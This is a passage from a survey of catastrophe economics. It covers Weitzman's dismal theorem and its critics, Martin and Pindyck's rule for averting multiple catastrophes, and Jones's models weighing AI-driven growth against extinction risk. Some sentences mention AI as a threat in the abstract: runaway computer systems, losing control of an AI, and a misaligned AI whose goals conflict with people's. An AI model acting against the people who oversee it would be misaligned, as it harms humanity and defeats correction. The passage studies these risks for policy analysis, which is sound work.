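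The first condition, that zero consumption is infinitely bad, has absurd consequences. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) illustrates this with an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under this condition, the world should pay whether the chance of impact is one in a million or $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention is prohibitively expensive.

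For the second condition, Nordhaus looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction $c$ of its starting level shrinks as $c^a$. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite as long as γ is less than $a$. Nordhaus estimated $a$ at about 4.2 across all disasters and about 2.4 for the very worst. Taking 3 as representative, he concluded that the theorem would apply only if γ were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. That threshold is too high by one, because his exponents describe the chance of falling below a given level, while his formula requires the density at that level. The corrected limit is 3, or about 2.4 for the worst collapses. The expected value is therefore still finite when γ is 2, but 2 is not far below the limit.

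When these countries collapsed, the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid. After a global catastrophe there would be no outside world to do so, so the national record may understate how far consumption could fall. A power-law tail in consumption also doesn't match Weitzman's proof, because it is only an exponential tail in the logarithm of consumption, and in the proof the logarithm has the fat tail. Nordhaus recognised that a fat tail in the logarithm is one more assumption the theorem needs.

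Nordhaus objected to averaging the tail estimates of 22 climate studies because several partly independent studies together should leave less uncertainty than a typical study alone. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that most of the studies were rival models, not repeated samples from one correct model. In the middle study, the chance of warming above 6.4°C was 5 per cent, and Weitzman would have found even 2 per cent disturbing.

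Nordhaus then used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice records to derive an upper limit on how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the past relationship between the two should overstate the effect of carbon dioxide alone. That relationship implied about 11°C of warming per doubling, and he suggested ruling out anything above about 12°C, which would make the expected loss finite.

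Weitzman answered that a limit on temperature does not limit the harm. Economists usually assume that warming of $T$ degrees leaves a fraction $1/(1+aT^2)$ of consumption, where $a$ is now a damage parameter. He preferred $e^{-aT^2}$. If both formulas are set to give a 2.5 per cent loss at 2.5°C, their results are almost identical at the temperatures for which anyone has data. At 20°C, which more than one doubling could produce even under Nordhaus's limit, the first leaves 38 per cent of consumption and the second 20 per cent. Weitzman could not prove that his formula was better, but he argued that nobody could disprove it.

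Nordhaus also expected societies to learn as the planet warmed and correct course. Weitzman doubted that they would have time, because about 35 per cent of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after a century and 20 per cent after a thousand years. But slow processes can also weaken the case for immediate action. Stand-Up Economist's *climate change fat tails my paper with gerard roe* points to the ocean's enormous heat capacity and the long time that very high climate sensitivities take to have their full effect. Weitzman accepted that for any given λ, discounting makes a catastrophe negligible if it is far enough in the future, but a high enough λ makes the catastrophe dominate again, whatever its date.

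### Bounded utility and finite payments

Robert Pindyck of MIT accepted that the distribution might have a fat tail but denied that an extra unit of consumption could be infinitely valuable. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution of warming with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, chosen so that both give about a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 20°C is 0.0045 per cent under the exponential and 1.7 per cent under the Pareto. Pindyck assumed that warming of $T$ degrees leaves consumption at $1/(1+T)$ and set γ to 2. Without a cap on marginal utility, its expected value is 13 with the thin tail and infinite with the fat one.

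Pindyck then capped the value of an extra unit, so that it stops rising beyond some temperature. If the cap applies from 5°C, where consumption has fallen by 83 per cent, his formulas give 10.4 for the thin tail and 7.9 for the fat one. The thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending because it puts more probability on moderately severe warming. A fat tail is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a strong climate policy.

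The same formulas also support Weitzman's argument. The fat-tailed figure is 27.6 if the cap applies only from 30°C, and 62.6 if it applies only once consumption has fallen to 1 per cent. The thin-tailed figure does not exceed 13 in these cases. Pindyck's cap removes the infinity, but with a fat tail, an analyst still has to know where to set the cap. Pindyck suggested basing it on the value of a statistical life or a multiple of that value, which is close to what Weitzman had done.

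John Horowitz and Andreas Lange made a different objection, that an infinite marginal value does not imply an infinite willingness to pay. Only the first guaranteed unit of future consumption has infinite value, and each unit that society sets aside makes the next one less valuable. Suppose γ is 2 and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that future consumption will be zero, but otherwise it will equal today's. The first unit stored has infinite value, yet if people can store consumption without loss and care equally about both periods, they do best to store only about 6 per cent of today's consumption.

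Their point shows that the theorem does not by itself require unlimited sacrifice. It is less reassuring when a policy would remove the whole risk. As the floor in the earlier table approaches zero, the marginal value goes to infinity and the payment approaches 100 per cent of consumption, which is finite but too large to be a usable recommendation. Nordhaus noted that the theorem contains no policy. If an asteroid is too large to deflect, the loss may be unlimited, but it has no bearing on how much to spend on deflection.

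Whether people would pay nearly everything depends on the utility function. Kenneth Arrow and Marcel Priebsch argued for one with both a lower and an upper bound. The upper bound also limits the possible gains from AI. Without a lower bound, a gamble can combine ever smaller chances with ever worse outcomes so that its expected utility is minus infinity, and the theory can no longer rank it sensibly against other bad gambles. If γ = 0.5, utility is $2\sqrt{c}$, which cannot fall below zero. The first sure unit of consumption still has infinite expected marginal utility if there is any chance of zero consumption, but people would pay only about 0.2 per cent of their consumption to remove a 0.1 per cent chance of total ruin.

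That demonstrates Horowitz and Lange's point well, but γ = 0.5 fits badly with how people behave at ordinary incomes. Pindyck gives 1.5 to 4 as the usual range for γ. A more realistic function would have a γ of about 2 at normal levels and flatten out near zero. The analyst then has to choose where it flattens, which is much the same as choosing where to set Weitzman's floor.

Bounding each person's utility may not keep the expected loss finite. Antony Millner showed that some ways of combining individual utilities make society treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad even though no individual does. For example, if each person's utility lies between 0 and 1 and society adds up the logarithms of these utilities to favour the worst off, a world in which everyone has zero utility has a value of minus infinity. Millner also thought that the usual welfare functions in climate economics are poorly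 suited to catastrophes that change the size of the population. He proposed an alternative, based on work in population ethics, that gives catastrophes less weight.

Weitzman's general reply to such proposals was that economists can remove the infinity by bounding utility, cutting off the distribution or adopting a stronger prior, but the resulting finite number depends on which method they choose and how they apply it. The critics showed that the literal infinity is a product of the model, but not that the estimate is stable once the infinity is removed.

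### Other disasters, including runaway computer systems

Nordhaus complained that anyone who took the theorem seriously would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over countless possible catastrophes. Weitzman replied that only about half a dozen deserved comparison with climate change. He listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He wrote that each might need its own analysis. He considered climate change the most worrying, but admitted that this might be little more than intuition.

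He gave detailed reasons for only two of the comparisons, and did not explain why runaway computers worried him less. With genetically modified crops, natural selection has already acted on countless combinations of genes, so people have strong prior reasons to doubt that an artificial one would take over the wild. For asteroids, they have data on orbits and past impacts. He estimated that, over two centuries, a climate disaster was about 10,000 times as likely as the impact of an asteroid of the size that arrives once in a hundred million years. In the model, $k$ is large for crops and $n$ is large for asteroids, but both are small for climate change.

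Neither reason applies to AI, because natural selection has not tested powerful AI systems and there is no record of earlier civilisations that built them. By the standard of $n+k$, AI is at least as strong a candidate as climate change, which has well-understood physics and a long geological record. But estimates for AI still rest mainly on judgement, whereas Weitzman also relied on peer-reviewed studies that quantified extreme warming. He thought no other candidate had comparable evidence.

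His argument about time is harder to apply to AI. He thought that climate change leaves somewhat more opportunity than biotechnology to learn and change course, because it develops slowly, but that its long delays could mean people learn too late. An AI system leaves behind nothing comparable to carbon dioxide that stays in the atmosphere for a thousand years, and its owners can switch it off while they still control it. If they lost control quickly, they would have even less time to learn than people have with climate change.

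The theorem fits AI less well than these reasons do. Its expected loss is infinite because it considers a continuous range of ever poorer futures, in which an extra unit of consumption becomes ever more valuable. Extinction is a single outcome with no survivors to consume anything, and an economist who assigns it a fixed utility gets a finite expected loss. That loss still depends strongly on λ. In the earlier example, avoiding the same 0.1 per cent risk is worth 9 or 91 per cent of consumption, depending on how bad ruin is.

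Avoiding one fat-tailed risk may also mean accepting another. Weitzman asked how the dangers of extreme warming compared with those of possible remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). For AI, the corresponding question is whether going without it would leave people more exposed to other disasters, and the theorem gives no way to answer it.

### What later work kept

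Nordhaus separated the theorem's strong claim from a weaker one with the example of officials deciding how far from a fault line people may build. The officials consider earthquakes that happen once in 100 years, then once in 1,000, then once in 10,000. If the safe distance hardly changes, they can ignore the tail. If it grows but levels off, the tail matters a great deal but the problem still has an answer. The dismal theorem describes a case in which the distance grows without limit. Nordhaus found no convincing evidence of such a case in climate change, although he thought other possibilities, from financial meltdowns to "robotic enslavement", justified keeping watch for one.

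Nordhaus and Weitzman both moved some way towards this middle position. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that no universal rule determines when to use cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. He had never recommended giving up all consumption to protect the climate. He suggested comparing the cost of cutting emissions with what people pay for other kinds of insurance, studying geoengineering as an emergency measure, and telling politicians plainly how much the results depend on guesses about extremes.

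The weaker claim, that unlikely outcomes account for much of the expected loss, has held up better than the claim that the loss is infinite. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, estimated that around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change comes from outcomes with a probability of 5 per cent or less. These outcomes matter so much, even when the expected loss is finite, because warming rises in proportion to climate sensitivity, damage rises faster than warming, and each further loss of consumption hurts more than the last.

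Computer simulations can also miss a small chance of ruin, because economists usually run a climate model many times with randomly chosen inputs and average the results. If the chance of ruin is 0.1 per cent, a set of 1,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no ruin. In the example where ruin leaves 1 per cent of consumption, the estimate of expected marginal utility from such a set would be 1, when the correct figure is about 11. Weitzman proposed sampling the worst scenarios far more often than they would occur by chance, and including losses of up to 99 per cent of consumption or more.

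## Several catastrophes at once: why they cannot be judged one by one

Weitzman counted about half a dozen catastrophes that deserved comparison with climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that society should not always avert them all, even if averting each one on its own is worth more than it costs. Projects on this scale change how much people can consume, so each one changes the value of the others.

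In the simplest example, two catastrophes are each certain to halve consumption at the same future date, so together they cut it to a quarter of today's level. With γ = 2 and no discounting, people would give up 40 per cent of their consumption, both now and at the later date, to avert one catastrophe while the other still threatened them. If the other did not exist, they would give up only 33 per cent. They would give up more when there are two because the second catastrophe, a background risk, leaves them poorer, and a further loss hurts poorer people more.

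Suppose that averting either catastrophe costs 35 per cent of consumption. Averting either one alone is worth 40 per cent, so each project is worthwhile when judged by itself. But once society has averted one, averting the other is worth only 33 per cent, less than it costs, so the best policy is to avert exactly one.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can judge projects one at a time because they are marginal. A braking system that adds $23 to the price of a car has no noticeable effect on the value of a flood barrier. A programme that prevents the loss of a fifth of all consumption does change that value, so an analyst cannot judge either the programme or the barrier without knowing what happens to the other.

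### A rule for choosing

In the full model, consumption grows steadily except when a catastrophe strikes. Each type of catastrophe has its own constant hazard rate, can strike more than once, and permanently removes a random share of consumption each time. Let $w_i$ be the largest share of consumption that people would give up, now and forever, to remove catastrophe $i$ while the others remain. Let $\tau_i$ be the share that removing it would cost, also forever. The ordinary test is whether $w_i$ exceeds $\tau_i$.

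For γ above 1, Martin and Pindyck convert both numbers into proportional changes in utility,

$$B_i=(1-w_i)^{1-\gamma}-1,\qquad K_i=(1-\tau_i)^{1-\gamma}-1,$$

where $B_i$ is the benefit and $K_i$ the cost. Society should then avert the set $S$ of catastrophes with the highest score

$$V(S)=\frac{1+\sum_{i\in S}B_i}{\prod_{i\in S}(1+K_i)}.$$

Doing nothing scores 1. The benefits add because each type of catastrophe contributes separately to the expected loss of utility. The costs multiply because each tax takes a share of what remains after the earlier ones.

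If averting each of three identical catastrophes is worth 20 per cent of consumption and costs 15 per cent, then with γ = 2, $B$ = 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25 and $K$ = 1/0.85 − 1 = 0.176.

| Number averted | 1 + sum of benefits | Product of costs | Score | Value of averting the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.176 | 1.063 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.384 | 1.084 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.628 | 1.075 | 14.3% |

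Society should avert two catastrophes and accept the third. When γ is 2, the scores mean that averting two is as good as a permanent 8.4 per cent rise in consumption with none averted, while averting all three is as good as a 7.5 per cent rise. As the final column shows, once two threats are gone, removing the third is worth 14.3 per cent of what people have left but costs 15 per cent.

An official who checked only the total would miss the mistake, because all three projects together are worth 42.9 per cent of consumption and cost 38.6 per cent. An additional project is worth doing only if $B/K$ exceeds 1 plus the benefits of averting the catastrophes already averted. Here $B/K$ is 1.42, which is above the threshold of 1.25 after one project but below the threshold of 1.5 after two, so the second project passes and the third fails.

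Starting with the best project and working down the list can also fail. In another of their examples, one catastrophe is worth half of consumption to avert and costs a third, while two others are worth 37.5 per cent each and cost 20 per cent each. If society could avert only one, it should pick the first (a score of 1.33, against 1.28 for either of the others). But averting all three scores 1.37, while averting only the second and third scores 1.41. In general, an analyst has to compare every possible combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each catastrophe added.

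At γ = 1 the interaction vanishes and the ordinary test is correct. As γ rises, society should avert fewer catastrophes, until at very high values it should avert only one. The ordinary test also works if the projects' costs and benefits change the growth rate of consumption rather than its level, though Martin and Pindyck think this is a much less reasonable way to describe the costs. The interaction remains if society can buy a partial reduction in a hazard rate. Halving the rate has half the benefit $B$ of eliminating it, and the hurdle still rises with everything else society averts.

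### Seven catastrophes

To show how the rule might work in practice, Martin and Pindyck applied it to seven threats, using what they stressed were rough numbers.

| Catastrophe | Hazard rate per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Worth at γ = 2 | Worth at γ = 4 | Avert at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic | 2% | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | both |
| Climate | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | γ = 4 only |
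| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | both |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | γ = 2 only |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | both |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | γ = 2 only |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | neither |

All seven catastrophes pass the ordinary test at both values of γ, yet society should avert only five at γ = 2 and four at γ = 4. When γ rises from 2 to 4, climate joins the group to avert because it is rare and severe, and a higher γ gives more weight to severe losses. Bioterrorism, which is ten times as likely but much milder, drops out.

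The figures for floods, storms and earthquakes come from a study of 196 countries, but the rest are closer to guesses. For nuclear terrorism, one author put the chance of an attack on an American city at about 50 per cent over ten years and others put it at around 5 per cent, so Martin and Pindyck took an average. The 3 per cent cost includes inspecting every shipping container that enters the United States. For pandemics, they found no estimate of the cost.

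With the table's figures and γ = 2, the rule gives a score of 1.273 for averting all seven catastrophes and 1.285 for averting the best five. Society would therefore lose about 0.9 per cent of consumption forever by following the ordinary test, and about 1.9 per cent at γ = 4. Those are large sums, but either policy is far better than doing nothing. On these numbers, the interaction between catastrophes matters more for deciding how many to avert than for deciding whether to act.

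### Adding lost lives

The worst effect of a pandemic is that people die. In the 2015 illustration, Martin and Pindyck counted each death as a fall in consumption. They developed this method in a later paper, which the *Economic Journal* published in 2021. In the draft, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020), they set the value of a statistical life at seven times lifetime consumption, the middle of the usual range, and asked what fall in a living person's consumption would be as bad as that person's death. The answer has the same form as Weitzman's floor, with 7 in place of λ. At γ = 2, a death is as bad as a fall to one eighth of previous consumption. An event that kills 5 per cent of the population is as bad as one that cuts everyone's consumption by 26 per cent.

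The model covers two threats, pandemics and economic collapses. In the milder of two scenarios, a pandemic arrives every 50 years on average and kills about 4 per cent of people, roughly as the 1918 influenza did in the United States. With γ = 3, people in the model would pay 9.5 per cent of their consumption to end pandemics. If the same events cut everyone's consumption by 4 per cent and killed nobody, they would pay about 1.8 per cent. In the more severe scenario, pandemics come twice as often and people would pay 18 per cent to end them.

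Background risk accounts for about a third of these sums. Without the threat of economic collapse, the 9.5 per cent would fall to 6.3. People would pay about 24 per cent to end economic collapses while pandemics continued, and about 29 per cent to end both threats, which is less than the sum of the separate figures. The simple scoring rule no longer applies once the model includes deaths, because a pandemic leaves the living and the dead with different levels of welfare. An analyst then has to calculate welfare directly for each combination of projects.

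The large figures come from scaling up the value of a statistical life, a method that Martin and Pindyck admit overstates what society would pay. If each life is valued at seven times lifetime consumption, the American population is worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. They also cite an estimate that people whose value of a statistical life is $8.4 million would pay only $447,000 to escape certain death. Reducing the multiple from seven to three roughly halves willingness to pay for ending pandemics, but it remains far above current spending.

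### Advanced AI as one threat among several

AI is not among the seven catastrophes, nor among the risks that Martin and Pindyck mention and set aside, such as nuclear war and asteroids. The rule still matters for AI, because money and skilled people that go to AI safety are not available for vaccines or nuclear security. The case for a large AI programme therefore depends on what else society protects itself against. If the projects already under way have benefits totalling 0.45, about the same as the best five at γ = 2, an AI programme that costs 5 per cent of consumption would have to be worth more than 7.1 per cent of consumption by the ordinary test.

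This applies to an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors poorer, but not to extinction, which neither model includes. In the first model, consumption falls but people go on living. In the second, the wealth of the dead passes to others, which requires survivors. The welfare formula from the first section, 1/(ρ + δ), suggests that extinction risk could reverse the interaction. With ρ at 2 per cent, removing a natural extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year raises the value of the future by 5 per cent. If AI adds a separate extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, removing the natural one raises it by only 3.3 per cent, because humanity is less likely to survive to enjoy the benefit. Making AI safe would then strengthen the case for protection against asteroids.

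AI could also change the other hazard rates. It might speed up vaccine development, but it might also help terrorists make pathogens. Martin and Pindyck allow one policy to reduce several risks at once, and they show that the same rule works for "bonanzas", projects such as basic research that make good surprises more likely. They do not consider a technology that is itself a threat and also makes some other threats less likely and others more likely.

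By their numbers, if AI halved the hazard rate for pandemics, the benefit at γ = 2 would be about 0.095, as much as that of eliminating nuclear terrorism. If AI also doubled the hazard rate for bioterrorism, the harm would be about 0.049, so the net effect would still be good. But a major pandemic is one of the threats that society should avert in any case. Once it has done so, AI's help with pandemics is worth nothing, while the added risk of bioterrorism remains. The value of AI and the value of society's other protections therefore depend on each other. *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2016) came closer to addressing this problem by letting the likelihood of each threat depend on policy and letting protection build up gradually.

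### Whether the interaction matters at present spending

A defender of the ordinary method can reply that all of this concerns projects costing several per cent of consumption, and that governments spend far less than that on catastrophes. In 2018, the entire budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion, while Martin and Pindyck put American willingness to pay to avoid pandemics at around $1 trillion a year. Spending on AI safety is also a tiny share of output.

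The package that Shulman and Thornley proposed would cost up to $40 billion a year, or about 0.3 per cent of American consumption, for an expected benefit of about $127 billion a year, or 0.9 per cent. If both are permanent, carrying out the package raises the hurdle for the next project from 1 to about 1.01 at γ = 2 and 1.03 at γ = 4. A difference that small would change hardly any decisions, so the reply is correct for a package of this size.

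The package passes partly because so little other protection is in place. Its ratio of benefit to cost is about 3.2. If society had already averted the five catastrophes most worth averting at γ = 2, the hurdle would be 1.45 and the package would still pass easily. If society had already averted the four most worth averting at γ = 4, the hurdle would be 4.8 and the package would fail.

The reply is also wrong about what creates the interaction. The hurdle depends on the benefits of the projects society has already undertaken, not on their cost, so a cheap project can raise it a lot by removing a large danger. In the 2015 table, averting pandemics costs only 2 per cent of consumption, but at γ = 4 it raises the hurdle for everything else from 1 to 3, which is enough by itself to rule out the projects against bioterrorism and earthquakes. Many small projects together can have the same effect.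 If averting each catastrophe is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent, society should stop after averting 17 at γ = 2 and six at γ = 4. Some economists have proposed spending several per cent of output on AI risk, and budgets of that size would be too large to judge separately from the other threats.

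## Whether to use advanced AI at all: growth against extinction

The catastrophes in Martin and Pindyck's models only do harm, so society has to decide how many of them to avert. Advanced AI might make everyone far richer or kill everyone, so society has to decide whether to use it at all. Charles Jones of Stanford University modelled that choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), with a journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024. He wanted to find out which assumptions the answer depends on, not to settle the question. He found that it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value and on whether AI would also help people live longer.

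### How long to run the AI

Suppose that AI raises consumption by a proportion $g$ for every year it runs, and that it carries a hazard rate δ of human extinction. A social planner, the imagined single decision-maker who chooses for everyone, picks the number of years $T$. To keep the model simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability $e^{-\delta T}$, and each of $N$ people then consumes $c=c_0e^{gT}$ a year from then on. Extinction has a utility of zero. With a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

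$$\frac{N}{\rho}\,e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0e^{gT}\right).$$

Running the AI a little longer raises survivors' utility at the rate $g\,c\,u'(c)$, where $u'(c)$ is the utility of an extra unit of consumption. It also puts the whole of $u(c)$ at risk at the rate δ. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

$$v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}=\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population and the discount rate cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

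Jones takes $v$ from the value of a statistical life. If a 40-year-old American has 40 years left and a statistical life is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, or about six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000. He assumes that AI would bring growth of 10 per cent a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years. If the hazard rate is 1 per cent, then $g/\delta$ is 10, and society should run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

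How much consumption must rise for $v$ to reach 10 depends on γ. If today's consumption is set at 1 and the constant in the utility function is chosen so that $v$ is 6 today, then $v$ equals $6+\ln c$ at γ = 1 and $7c-1$ at γ = 2. Consumption then has to rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, if γ = 1, but only by a factor of 11/7, or about 1.6, if γ = 2.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
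|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

A planner with γ = 1 would therefore accept a 1 in 3 chance of human extinction. Although consumption rises 55-fold if humanity survives, taking the risk raises expected utility only from 6 to 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, the same gain as a certain doubling of consumption.

If the hazard rate is 2 per cent, $g/\delta$ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should not use the AI at all, even with γ = 1. The planner's decision changes at a hazard rate of 10/6, or about 1.7 per cent a year. Jones calls his two risk values "completely made up", and no existing estimate is precise enough to show whether the true rate is above or below 1.7 per cent.

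In this model the economy grows only while the AI is running. In an online post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024), Tom Houlden instead let consumption grow at 2 per cent a year without AI and spread the risk over time. With γ = 1.01 and a 1 per cent hazard rate, the best period of AI use fell from 37 years to 15, which cut the total chance of extinction from about 31 to 14 per cent. In another case the AI was no longer worth using. The correction matters less if AI brings very fast growth, since 2 per cent a year then adds little.

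### The largest one-time risk worth taking

Jones's second model replaces the choice of years with a single decision. If society adopts AI, everyone dies immediately with probability $p$. Otherwise consumption grows faster for ever. The planner takes the total view and adds up the discounted utility of everyone alive at each date. Births increase the future population and deaths reduce it, so the planner effectively discounts at

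$$r=\rho-b+m,$$

where $b$ is the birth rate and $m$ the yearly chance that a person dies. Jones sets $m$ at 1 per cent and the rest at 1 per cent, so $r$ is 2 per cent. With γ = 2, and the starting population set at 1, total welfare is

$$U=\frac{7}{r}-\frac{1}{r+g}.$$

The first term is the value of a future in which everyone always has the highest possible utility, 7. The second is the utility lost because consumption is finite. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent and $U$ = 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, it grows at 10 per cent and $U$ = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The planner should adopt AI if $(1-p)\times341.7$ exceeds 325, so the largest acceptable extinction risk is 4.9 per cent.

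If AI made consumption infinite overnight, the second term would vanish and $U$ would rise to 350, but the acceptable risk would still be only 7.1 per cent. This is because the average American already has a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
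| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, which is consistent with many economists' use of values above 1.

The ceiling itself is open to doubt, because economists estimate γ from people's choices among existing goods. Philip Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably conclude that utility levels off as people acquire more horses. That would be true of horses, but it would not account for later inventions such as antibiotics and telephones. As Houlden puts it, someone with unlimited wealth today can live better than someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago. If AI brought new goods that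 raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the acceptable risk with 10 per cent growth would rise from 4.9 to 17 per cent. No one can estimate the value of goods that have not been invented, so the low figures at γ = 2 are less certain than the mathematics makes them look.

### Longer lives

An AI that could speed up growth so much might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves mortality from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The effective discount rate $r$ falls to 1.5 per cent, and with γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth,

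$$U=\frac{7}{0.015}-\frac{1}{0.115}\approx458.$$

The acceptable risk is now 29 per cent. Almost all of the increase comes from longer lives, since halving mortality with no extra growth would justify a risk of 26 per cent. Extra consumption can add at most one unit to a year's utility, but an extra year of life adds at least six. Extinction also takes away years of life, so the loss from extinction and the gain from longer lives are measured in the same unit. A summary of Jones's 2023 lecture for Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, calls this trade-off "lives vs lives".

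A planner who cares more about future generations accepts less extinction risk if AI only makes people richer, but can accept more if AI also lowers mortality. When Jones lowers $\rho-b$ from 1 to −0.45 per cent, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption drops from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent at γ = 2, and it approaches zero as $r$ does. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. The effective discount rate is then 0.55 per cent without AI and 0.05 per cent with it, so the future is worth about 1,230 units without AI and 14,000 with it. A 9 per cent chance of surviving with AI is therefore worth about as much as a certain future without it.

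This result depends on assuming that births remain a fixed proportion of the population. Lower mortality then makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After a thousand years it is about 150 times as large as it would have been without AI, and on the total view every additional person counts.

Jones also considers a world in which the same number of people are born each year, with no discounting. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population once, and the acceptable risk is at most 50 per cent. He concludes that the fixed birth rate is not important, since 50 per cent is still enormous. But people who live twice as long might instead have children half as often, which would keep the population the same size. If the planner in this case discounts at 2 per cent, the acceptable risk for 10 per cent growth at γ = 2 is again 4.9 per cent. The mortality result therefore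 requires either a larger population or a planner who cares how long particular people live.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), varies the value of population directly. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in Jones's original. It falls to 36 or 8 per cent if each additional person counts for less than the last, depending on how quickly their value declines. The 36 per cent figure is doubtful because the calculation takes the logarithm of a starting population set at 1. That logarithm is zero, so the calculation gives no value to the people alive at the start.

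### How far life is above zero

Jones uses the value of a statistical life to set how much better present life is than extinction, which has a utility of zero. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner measured this difference another way and got a far more cautious answer. With γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 per cent and AI-driven growth of 30 per cent a year, they found that a planner should accept at most a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction. At γ = 2, the limit is about 1 in 87,000.

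Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model, and would put the value of a statistical life near $700 million. If this value of a year of life, $v$, is 6 and the rest of their model is unchanged, the acceptable risk is about 16 per cent at γ = 1.5 and 8 per cent at γ = 2. The two models therefore disagree mainly about the value of life. Jones has better evidence on that, at least for what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves.

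Growiec and Prettner also asked when a planner would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone eventually. On their main assumptions, the planner would accept it if extinction came at least 196 years after AI took over. With $v$ at 6, the minimum is only 63 years, because a discount rate of 3 per cent gives later generations little weight.

Zero might also be the wrong value for a world without humans. A forum essay, *The standard case for delaying AI*, argues that a utilitarian who is impartial between species should count the welfare of any sentient AIs that outlive us, although it accepts that human extinction would be terrible. If a world of AIs were worth half as much as the human future without AI, the acceptable risk for 10 per cent growth at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 9.3 per cent. If AI instead created a world as bad as the human future without AI is good, the acceptable risk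 would fall to 2.5 per cent.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, would harm people, and doesn't ask what it would gain by doing so. That may be a reason to estimate a lower risk, but it doesn't change how much risk is worth taking.

### Is a 10 per cent chance of extinction as bad as 10 per cent of people dying?

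Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equally bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of people, because each person faces a 10 per cent chance of death in either case. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that this view would lower the acceptable risk.

In his second model, the equality again depends on the fixed birth rate. Under that assumption, a population that loses a tenth of its members is permanently a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been. If the survivors had more children and restored the population, only extinction would be a permanent loss.

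Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, worked out how this affects the discount rate. A selfish person has no reason to distinguish between dying individually and dying in an extinction, so they discount the future by the sum of the two yearly chances. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants subtracts the birth rate from that sum, because children continue a family line when its members die, though not if the species dies out. In a population of constant size, births cancel individual deaths and only the chance of extinction remains. For people who think this way, halving ordinary mortality does little to justify a risk of extinction, and Jones's 29 per cent is much too high.

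Actual spending suggests that governments give extinction less weight, if anything. In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025) roughly estimates that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses. She was discussing *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, a later paper in which Jones asks how much to spend on safety and values extinction in the same way. The public may mind extinction less than the sum of individual deaths. But people find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and each country would like others to pay, so low spending is weak evidence of how bad people think extinction would be.

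### The world without AI, and the option to wait

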